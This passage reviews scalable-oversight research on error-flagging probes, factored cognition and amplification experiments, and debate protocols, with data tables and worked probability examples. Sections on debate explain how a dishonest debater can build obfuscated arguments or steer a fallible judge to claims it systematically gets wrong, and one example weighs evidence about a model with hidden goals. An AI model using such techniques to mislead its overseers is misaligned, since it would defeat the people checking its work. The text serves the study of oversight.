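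Participants also reacted weakly to the number of errors. Someone who cared only about average earnings would bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success. If they expected the tool to keep performing as it had in the demonstration, their bid would fall from 45 cents after one error to 25 cents after five. Bids actually fell by 6 cents. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their own ability. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, which may not predict how carefully somebody checks its work.

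### Signals that could flag a doubtful leaf

If judges can't examine every leaf closely, a warning signal could point them to the ones most likely to be wrong. A common measure of such a signal is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one. Guessing scores 0.5, and ADeLe's predictor scored 0.75 to 0.84.

Models' stated difficulty ratings are much worse at predicting mistakes. Li and colleagues also had 21 models rate each question's difficulty in their comparison of models with students on four exams. These ratings predicted the models' own mistakes with an average AUROC of 0.56. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 0.67. But the models were rating difficulty for students and could see the correct answer. A model that rated its own chance of success without seeing the answer might do better. In the economics exam mentioned earlier, models did fail more often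 on the problems they had rated harder.

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, contain more information about its coming mistakes. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple statistical classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model's answer would be right, using activations from just before the answer started. On maths problems, the probes' AUROC was mostly between 0.7 and 0.85.

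Probes became less reliable when models reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, longer reasoning raised accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of the simplest kind of probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76. The AUROCs measure how well the probes predicted when a majority vote of five answers would be wrong, which is useful because flagging only mistakes that voting would remove anyway adds little.

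Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that activations reflect how hard a problem is for people more clearly than how hard it is for the model. On competition problems with known results for school students, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but at only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. This may help explain why difficulty ratings predict models' mistakes so poorly. Using a probe requires access to the model's activations and a set of training questions with known answers. A new split may also produce leaves unlike the training questions.

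The table shows what different AUROC values would mean in practice, assuming that mistakes are rare and that the scores for right and wrong leaves follow bell curves of the same width.

| AUROC | Wrong leaves found by checking the most doubtful 10% | Leaves to check to find 90% of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (stated ratings, average) | 14% | 86% |
| 0.67 (stated ratings, GPT-5) | 25% | 75% |
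| 0.78 (probe, GPT-OSS-20B with little reasoning) | 42% | 58% |
| 0.84 (best maths-specialist model with a simple probe) | 55% | 45% |
| 0.95 (hypothetical) | 85% | 15% |

Finding a wrong leaf doesn't lower the error floor unless somebody then corrects it. Suppose a flag marks a share $s$ of the wrong leaves and a share $a$ of the right ones. A second judge corrects a share $c$ of the wrong leaves it receives, but also changes a share $w$ of the right ones to wrong answers. If the original error rate is $f$, the new one is

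$$f' = f(1 - sc) + (1-f)aw$$

The floor falls only if $fsc$ is larger than $(1-f)aw$. Suppose there are 1,000 leaves with a 1% error rate, and a flag with an AUROC of 0.84 marks 10% of the right leaves and between five and six of the ten wrong ones. If the second judge corrects half of the wrong leaves it receives and spoils 2% of the right ones, the expected number of wrong leaves falls only from 10 to about 9.2. If the original error rate were 0.1%, the judge would spoil about seven right leaves for every wrong one it corrected.

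## Factored cognition and amplification in experiments

When a tree of subtasks gives a wrong answer, a leaf's answer may have been wrong, the task may have been split badly, or a worker may have lacked context the leaf needed. Since 2018 researchers have run whole trees, first with people and later with models. They ran into all three problems and couldn't always tell them apart.

### Trees that didn't finish

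Ought, the non-profit that presented factored cognition, first ran experiments with people because it thought the models of the time were too weak for open-ended reasoning. In late 2018, groups of 7 to 10 people split up reading questions from the SAT, usually with 90 seconds for each subtask. Ought (2018) reports that questions which take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. The sessions lasted an hour, so the groups solved only a few of the questions they tried. Ought was still confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice.

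*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a parallel experiment in which people passed programming puzzles down a chain instead of splitting them into a tree. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the puzzle. The 103 programmers started 40 puzzles and solved four. The relay format may not explain all the failures, because the 48 hours of work averaged only 72 minutes per puzzle, and one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Some players might also have failed alone.

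The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because of a one-line bug that no player found in their ten-minute turn. One player recalled spending entire turns reading a ten-page document of earlier attempts. The same player made the most progress when the next step was self-contained, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans don't conclude that splitting up the work was itself the problem.

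In 2019 Ought switched from producing answers to judging them, partly because producing anything interesting took extremely large trees. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new set-up, in which a judge who could read only 650 characters of an album review chose between two answers about it, one from an honest expert and one from an expert trying to mislead. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a new judge chose between the experts' replies in the same way.

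These trees also grew large. In one, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions and 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. It concluded that several people would have to do each subtask, because even skilled participants made avoidable mistakes.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's most informative experiment used argument trees that were completed before judging began. An expert read a film review and wrote a true or false claim about it, and had to be at least 90% sure which it was. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using subclaims and quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes as rebuttals. Each judge estimated how likely one step was to hold, without seeing the review or the other steps. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

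Ought (2020) analysed 49 of these trees, which had about four steps each and at least four judges per step. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the best pass mark, which Ought chose after seeing the results, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were correct. Under a more ordinary rule, requiring about three quarters of the judges to rate each step above 50%, accuracy fell below 60%.

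Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and the aggregator compounds the resulting errors. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, the aggregator rejects 34% of true claims that have four-step trees.

Ought looked for the causes of each failure under the ordinary rule and often found more than one. Nine false claims passed. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of those nine trees, and eight of the nine had steps that were too complex. Twelve true claims failed, and in eight of those cases the experts had made mistakes when they wrote the claim or built the argument. Another common cause was evidence too indirect to fit into a small tree.

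One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Judges wrongly accepted the step from these subclaims to the claim, since the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its politics.

Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotes called them "kids" and "brats", but the full review made clear that they were immature adults. Ought describes such cases with probabilities. If $S$ is the claim, $q$ the quote and $t$ the whole text, then

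$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6, \qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

A judge who reasons correctly from the quote alone will get the claim wrong. Adding judges wouldn't help, because the better they reason, the more they will agree on the wrong answer.

### What a worker can't see

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. This is a form of amplification in which the way the task is split is fixed. It is also a form of recursive reward modelling, because the lower-level summaries help people evaluate the higher-level ones.

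A model summarising *Pride and Prejudice* mistook an invitation to dance for a proposal of marriage. In the passage, somebody asks for the main character's hand, and the model had only that passage and summaries of earlier ones, not the rest of the chapter, which makes the meaning clear. Raters compared each summary only with the text it directly summarised. A rater at the lowest level would have had little reason to object, and a rater one level up would have taken the proposal as fact, so the summary of the book could be wrong even if every summary passed its check.

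People who had read the books gave over 5% of the best model's summaries six points out of seven, a score that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, however, the model's summaries scored much lower than human ones. Its whole-book summaries scored lower than its work on any of the subtasks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level. Part of the gap may come from a stricter standard, since only the raters of whole-book summaries knew the book and could notice lost context.

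Training the higher levels was difficult too. Each improvement at the bottom changed the summaries that the levels above received, so the model always worked on inputs somewhat different from its training data. Training on the whole tree gave no better results than training on its first small branch. This matters for amplification because it depends on training a model on the output of earlier rounds.

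Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured how much performance drops when the workers are separated. They gave a model from the Claude 1.3 generation 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared three ways of answering: reasoning step by step, writing and answering subquestions in one continuous text, and answering each subquestion in a separate context that didn't include the original question.

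| | Step by step | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Splitting the question lowered the score by almost nothing, but separating the workers lowered it by about four points. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then repeated them instead of fixing them.

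The second row measures faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning a model states is the reasoning that led to its answer. If researchers plant a mistake in the reasoning and the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. Separate contexts did best on this test, which is good for anyone who wants to check the steps. But a model that follows its stated steps will also follow the wrong ones, so a mistake spreads easily. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning more often reached the same answer despite the mistake.

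Separation can also keep out harmful context, because a worker who never sees the user's wrong suggestion can't defer to it. After subtracting the losses in the last row from the accuracies in the first, accuracy is about 65% for step-by-step reasoning and 73% for separate contexts. So on these questions, the benefit of separation outweighed its drawbacks when the original question was misleading.

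### When only the steps can go wrong

Arithmetic divides exactly into steps, so it can isolate the effect of wrong steps. In an early test, EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3 evaluate nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. The model either answered directly or rewrote the expression one operation at a time. An expression's depth is the minimum number of operations that must be done in sequence. A second task used functions that called one another, so the work branched, and GPT-3 split the problems and combined the results in separate requests.

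| Depth | Nested, step by step | Nested, direct | Branching, split | Branching, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 22% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 0.9% | 0% |

Splitting problems into steps helped GPT-3 at every depth, but it still got most of the deeper problems wrong. EleutherAI observed that a single wrong step often made the final answer wrong. The steps also got harder as the expressions got deeper, perhaps because the model had to copy out the rest of the expression each time. At depth three, nearly half the responses were malformed, often with unbalanced brackets.

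Accuracy fell faster on the branching task. In EleutherAI's examples, each function needs two results from the level below. If errors are independent, the success rate at one level is at most the square of the rate at the level below, which gives upper limits of 4.8% at depth two and 0.3% at depth three. Actual accuracy was slightly higher, possibly because errors clustered on certain problems. The worked examples in the published prompt also contain arithmetic mistakes, such as 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 becoming 35 + 38, which may also have lowered accuracy.

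GPT-3 is from 2020, so these percentages are out of date. But the experiment shows that splitting a task can greatly improve a model's results without making them reliable.

### Models that call other models

In more recent systems, a model writes a program that does the splitting. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) put a long text into a programming environment instead of the model's prompt. The top model receives the text's length and a short extract. It then writes code to search the text, split it and call another model on the pieces, in a loop if necessary. At depth 0 the top model can run code but can't call other models, and each further depth allows one more level of calls. GPT-5 was the top model, and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the calls.

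| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code only (depth 0) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large code base | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Labelling entries and combining the labels | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

On the code base, most of the improvement came from handling the text with a program, and some of the texts were too long for GPT-5 to read alone. Calls to other models mattered more for labelling, where each entry needs a small judgement that code can't easily make. Labelling suits decomposition because a loop can go through every entry, and the model can mostly label each one without knowing the others.

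The gains from deeper recursion are uncertain because the task with pairs had only 20 questions. Recursive calls also don't always help. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the open model Qwen3-Coder scored 66 on the code base task without calls and 56 with them.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the experiment with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that splitting an easy task made it harder. Working alone, both models found a phrase hidden in a long text every time. With one level of calls, DeepSeek succeeded 85% of the time and Kimi 90%. With two levels, DeepSeek fell to 70% and Kimi stayed at 90%. DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. In one failure, it answered a question about "magic numbers" in the text with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it must have known from training. The question may itself have been faulty, since the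 printed version refers to the magic numbers "for unknown".

On the labelling task, Wang reports that one level of calls raised DeepSeek's score from 0% to 42.1%. Wang explains in an appendix that in the run that scored zero, the model had found the answers but hadn't put them in the required format, so the increase doesn't show better reasoning. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone and 60% with one level of calls. The further drops at depth two are one or two questions out of 20, too few to support Wang's conclusion that deeper recursion breaks current models. The losses on easy retrieval are more convincing, and they fit the earlier splitting condition, because extra steps can only lower the score of a model that already succeeds every time.

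Training can make models better at splitting tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 recorded runs by a larger one, and its scores with recursive calls rose by a median of 28%. They focused the training on the top model's job of handling the text and making calls, because they considered answering a call much like answering any other question. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how models learn a stricter form of recursion, in which each call opens a fresh context, the model reads only that context while working there, and only the answer goes back to the caller. A similar separation lowered the Claude model's score by four points in 2023.

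### Do most real problems resist splitting?

The main objection to factored cognition comes from ordinary workplaces. Critics argue that companies have strong incentives to divide mental work well but still do it badly, even when everyone means well. A product designer who can program tends to build a better product than a designer and a programmer who must explain things to each other. Engineers who work together often need to know much of each other's work, because the best solution to a hardware problem may be a different algorithm. Critics accept that some work splits well, as on assembly lines, but a method for solving AI alignment would have to split many problems and could fail if even one of them can't be split.

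This objection would stand even if every leaf were answered perfectly. In the *Pride and Prejudice* example, a flawless reader of that one passage could still have reported a proposal of marriage. In EleutherAI's expressions, by contrast, the split was sound but the steps were wrong. Voting removes random errors at the leaves but can't supply missing context. Giving each worker more context conflicts with the aim of reducing those errors, because it makes the leaves larger and therefore easier to get wrong.

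Defenders reply that copies of one model don't compete for credit or promotion, and that economists usually attribute the inefficiency of large organisations to conflicting interests. Critics answer that small companies whose staff share a goal have coordination problems too. They add that workers choosing what to send up the tree could unintentionally favour messages that are persuasive but wrong.

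A stronger reply is that designers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Critics accept this difference but want it tested. Defenders also point to scale, since 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate an organisation of $2^{100}$ workers. This argument is less convincing without evidence that such organisations improve as they grow, and critics think real ones get worse.

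Critics and defenders both cite the relay experiment as support, but it does little to decide between them because both expected it to fail. Critics repeat a participant's account that progress rarely built up, and that one person solved a puzzle by ignoring the notes and working alone. In some of the published attempts, however, players did build on each other's code. One defender had predicted before the experiment that a hard puzzle would take over 50 times as long by relay, because ten minutes is too short to explain anything complicated.

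The other experiments suggest that splitting a task does more damage when its subtasks rely more on the rest of the task. Splitting lowered scores by a few points on short factual questions and did more harm on tasks involving novels, but it improved the labelling of long lists. None of these tasks resembles open-ended research, where critics expect splitting to fail.

### Subtasks on which experts disagree

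Even if a task splits well and every worker has enough context, experts may not agree on the answers to some leaf subtasks. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The subtask mentioned earlier, judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, may be one of these, however finely somebody splits the larger question.

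Adding more judges averages out random disagreement but doesn't correct a bias they all share. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose shared mistakes, as they did with the theory that light travels through an aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because people might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous model.

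They concede that decomposition still helps if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but this needs qualifying under the rule "all must be true". A judge who is right about the whole 70% of the time and about each of four parts 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four parts right only 66% of the time.

Shared errors cause a separate problem when somebody combines the results, as in the earlier example of ten papers on whether a new model is safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has hidden goals. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the model is safe, and has a one in three chance of being reassuring if it isn't. If all ten are reassuring and their errors are independent, the odds of hidden goals fall to

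$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 0.000004$$

or about four in a million. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the framework behind all ten papers is mistaken, in which case they would be reassuring whatever the model was like. The odds become

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \left[0.95\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{10} + 0.05\right] \approx 0.0125$$

which is a probability of about 1.2%. Further papers based on the same framework would barely lower it.

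In practice, nobody knows the 5% figure. Errors can be shared because the AIs doing the research have the same weights and training data, human reviewers have the same biases, or the papers use the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues add that papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them appear related. An AI could simplify the combination by picking out a few key papers, but people would then have to trust its choice.

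Existing protocols mostly combine subtasks by simple rules. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument. But a safety assessment has to combine probabilities whose errors are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring how well models do this by having them predict sets of related events. They also suggest testing oversight methods on problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't, to see whether the methods lead non-experts to the right answer.

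## Debate when the judge can be wrong about a small claim

Factored cognition and amplification need an answer to every leaf question, but a debate can end after the judge has looked at only one. This may protect debate from the errors that build up in a large tree, though only if a dishonest debater can't predict which small claims the judge will get wrong.

### Following one debate down to a leaf

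Suppose a code change affects ten files. Alice claims that the change is safe and supports this with a claim about each file. Bob objects to the claim about the seventh file. Alice then makes ten claims about functions in that file, and Bob objects to the fourth, that a function never returns an empty result. The function is six lines long, so the judge reads it and decides who is right.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested rules of this kind with human debaters and judges. In each round the debaters state claims and objections, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A debater can also dispute how a claim was split, for example by arguing that a change can be unsafe even if all ten files are safe.

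If Alice argued for every file in the same way, the full tree would have 100 leaves, but the judge reads only one. The other 99 still matter because Bob could have chosen any of them and had an incentive to choose a false one.

Suppose the judge gets 1% of leaves wrong and these errors are random. Someone who checked all 100 leaves would misjudge at least one of them $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ of the time, by the compounding formula from earlier. In the debate the judge makes a single judgement, and Bob can't tell in advance when it will be wrong, so an honest debater loses only about 1% of the time. This assumes that Bob can find the false leaf if there is one. A vote among several judgements of that leaf would lower the 1%.

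### Errors that an opponent can find

Suppose instead that the judge is always wrong about the same 1% of possible leaves, and that Bob knows which ones. Alice's claim is true, and her argument depends on all 100 of its leaves. Her argument then has a 63% chance of containing a leaf the judge would get wrong. If it does, Bob can find that leaf among the 100, steer the debate to it and win, even though the judge still looks at only one leaf.

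The table shows how often Alice would lose with a correct argument. In the last column, Bob recognises only one in ten of the leaves that the judge gets wrong, and picks a leaf at random if he recognises none.

| Necessary leaves | Random errors | Systematic errors, Bob knows them all | Systematic errors, Bob recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 10% |
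| 1,000 | 1% | over 99.9% | 64% |

These numbers are only an illustration, based on the assumptions that the judge's mistakes on different leaves are independent and that Alice can't rebuild her argument to avoid a leaf the judge gets wrong. In practice, she might split that leaf further or support the claim in another way.

Systematic errors also help a dishonest Alice because she chooses how to argue. If she can think of 100 ways to defend a false claim, each with one false leaf, there is a 63% chance that the judge would accept at least one of those leaves. An honest Bob could then lead the judge to the false leaf and still lose.

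Model judges make largely systematic errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between a model's errors when it judges the same item several times, where 0 means the errors are independent. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the stronger MiniMax models. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent.

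Some of these errors are easy to exploit without knowing anything about the subject. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the two answers swapped places, and the MiniMax models did so in 12% to 15%. These judges compared whole answers rather than leaves. Such biases may have less effect on judgments of a short factual leaf, but these experiments did not test that.

### A budget of wrong answers

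*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to make debate safe even if the judge makes systematic errors. Irving treats debate as a shortcut for a computation that would consult people at every leaf but is impractical to run. If people are wrong about the same things every time, even the full computation can give an unsafe answer, so training debaters to reproduce it perfectly wouldn't help. Irving has called this a big issue, and gives the example of judges who are too optimistic about new AI safety schemes.

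The proposal weakens the assumption that the judge is reliable. It assumes only that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from $\mu$, a distribution that gives the probability of each possible question coming up. Nobody needs to know which questions the judge gets wrong.

The debate then gets an extra rule. Alice defends a statement and Bob challenges it. Bob chooses a classifier $R$, which marks some questions for rejection, so that

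$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left(R(x) = 1\right) \le \varepsilon$$

Whenever the debate reaches a question that $R$ marks, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If Alice's false argument relies on questions the judge gets wrong, Bob can mark those questions and supply the right answers. But Bob can also overwrite correct answers. With no limits on the debaters' computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions.

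A true claim that needs all 100 of its leaves would therefore lose if Bob could mark even one of them. Under this rule, Alice has to replace such a fragile argument with one that has enough independent support. For the code change, she might combine a proof about the database queries with tests that would expose an unsafe query even if the proof were wrong.

The classifier is far too large to write down in a debate, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. For each question, the protocol asks Cliff whether to reject it and then resets him, so that he can't change his strategy between questions. Sampling questions from $\mu$ shows whether Cliff rejects too many. By the $3/N$ bound from earlier, about 3,000 samples without a rejection would support a limit of 0.1% on the share he rejects. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which questions to reject anywhere in the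 tree, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

### Which questions count

The proposal depends heavily on whether $\mu$ describes the questions people normally meet or those that trained debaters bring to the judge. Irving warns that the two sets of questions could be very different. An engineer might be right about 99.9% of everyday code questions but wrong about most questions on one obscure language feature. If trained debaters learned to build their arguments around that feature, a low error rate on everyday questions would provide little protection.

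Developers can observe the questions that trained debaters produce, but they may not know the distribution of everyday questions. In either case, an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ for the judge remains an assumption. A protocol could output "uncertain" when the debaters' questions look too unfamiliar, but it would then often give no answer to the new kinds of question for which people most need AI advice.

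Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, raised two objections in a comment on the post. One was that measuring $\varepsilon$ requires correct answers to compare with the judge's, and these are unavailable for many important questions. Irving replied that more experts or more time can sometimes produce better answers, if $\mu$ is known. Another option is to increase $\varepsilon$ until the protocol stops making useful progress, then reduce it a little. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that the protocol can guard against while still making useful progress, which may be smaller than the judge's actual error rate.

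Dai also objected that any particular argument uses only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to reject everything relevant to it. Dai's example replaces the human judge with an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. If $\mu$ covers all programs equally, Bob can overwrite every answer relevant to the program under debate and stay within his limit. Alice could then win only by proving her claim without the oracle.

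The same problem arises with ordinary numbers. If $\mu$ covers a million equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, Bob can mark 1,000 of them. Even if an argument had three independent lines of support with 100 leaves each, Bob could mark all 300 leaves. If $\mu$ covered only those 300 leaves, he couldn't mark any. But that would assume the judge makes no mistakes on them, which is the assumption the proposal was meant to avoid.

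Dai asked whether Bob picks the classifier after seeing the main question, since the objection depends on that. In the version with Cliff, the question does come first. Irving's reply dealt only with how to set $\varepsilon$, so the objection is still unanswered.

In another comment, Roger Dearnaley argued that people need a much richer theory of human error. Tiredness tends to produce fairly random mistakes, while flattery and manipulation can push mistakes in a chosen direction. The debaters in the proposal may therefore make the judge wrong more often, in which case an error rate measured when nobody is trying to mislead the judge would be too low, even for the same questions.

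### When splitting makes the parts harder

Debate can also fail when the judge is right about every small claim. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a few flawed steps that neither debater can locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

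Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that serves as a challenge in cryptography. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, although nobody has found its factors. Suppose Alice falsely claims that it has no prime factors and supports this with two subclaims:

1. It has no prime factor below some number $X$.
2. It has no prime factor above $X$.

Barnes and Christiano point out that Bob knows at least one of these claims is false but not which. If he could reliably tell, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor. The original question is easy, but the split turns it into parts that nobody can answer, which violates the premise that each part is easier than the whole.

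If the debate continues anyway, Bob has to guess which half to dispute in each round. After about 1,000 halvings, he will almost certainly reach a true claim that a particular number isn't a factor of RSA-2048. The judge checks it and correctly sides with Alice, so she wins even though her original claim is false, and a better judge or a vote wouldn't have prevented this.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. Bob could probably convince the judge that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in an ordinary proof, so his failure to find a factor means little. But Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and saw no general way to tell these arguments from honest ones.

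To build an obfuscated argument, Alice looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim must also be strong enough to support her answer. She argues for it and then repeats the process. If her answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in 1,000. But Alice and Bob may not know which ones are false.

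Honest arguments can also contain many claims with only small disagreements about each. Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already contained about 30 claims. The largest disagreement at a leaf was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely. If 30 necessary claims were each 96% likely and independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only 29%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favor the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. A judge with an error floor of 1% or more would struggle to make such distinctions.

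Checking an argument's steps at random works only if flaws are common. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding it. With 100 flaws, the chance of finding at least one is about 65%. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. This limit doesn't appear in the original mathematical guarantees because they assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

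*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls this problem the main way a debate could fail to reach the same result as the full computation. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a newer protocol, covered in the next section, can deal with obfuscated arguments if the conclusion doesn't depend on a few subclaims.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

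Most experiments with language models have used much simpler debates, in which the judge reads a short exchange about the whole question instead of following the debate down to one small claim. These experiments show whether arguments help a fallible judge, but they don't measure how often a dishonest debater could steer a recursive debate to a small claim the judge gets wrong.

The best-known early success of debate depended on hiding information from the judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Debate helped both people and weaker models find the right answer, and people judged more accurately.

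The debaters may have helped simply by telling the judge what was in the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this with nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and logic. On the three sets where only the debaters could read a source article, judges did better with debate than when they answered alone, but no better than when they were given the article. On the other sets, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped a little or not at all.

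Debate consistently beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Consultancy was a weak baseline because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In a fairer test, the AI chose which answer to defend. Judges believed a consultant equally often whether it was right or wrong, but they were better at rejecting a wrong answer when a second AI argued against it.

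### Debates with nothing hidden

Experiments from 2026 show that debate can help without hidden information, but not reliably. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. These are some of the results:

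| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were larger than chance would readily explain. People started below 50% partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the general topic. Their improvement is encouraging, but their final score of 57.6% is not, because the percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is too few to distinguish that score from guessing. People who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and the gap between their final score and the debate group's could also be due to chance.

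Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge knowledge that the judge lacks. The model judges probably knew most of the facts already, so they had less to gain. The experiment hid no source text from the judges, but the human judges were not experts on the topics and probably lacked facts that the debaters knew.

They also tested whether a jury of models does better than a single judge. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-member juries from 58.3% to 64.3%, but didn't help juries made of copies of one model. The diverse juries differed in both their models and their assigned personalities, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

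In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave judges full access to programming and logic puzzles and to a stronger model's solutions. Another copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with each solution. Compared with consultancy, debate improved judging in three of five debater-judge pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted.

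Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it. A judge that did this at a leaf would add little, however small the claim. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings.

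A single critique was also about as useful as a longer exchange, since removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges' accuracy. The experiment therefore supports having an independent critic more than back-and-forth debate.

Very weak judges can do worse after a debate than after reading independent explanations. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. As judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B averaged 19.6% on their own, 49.2% after a debate, and 57.0% when each model explained its answer independently. The debate score is about what they would have got by picking one of the two models' answers at random.

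Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the two models worked together to resolve their disagreement. But the judge accepted the answer they agreed on in at least 99.5% of cases, so it had almost no effect on the result. Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and acknowledge that a dishonest model would be a problem for their method as well as for debate.

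### Training debaters against a fixed judge

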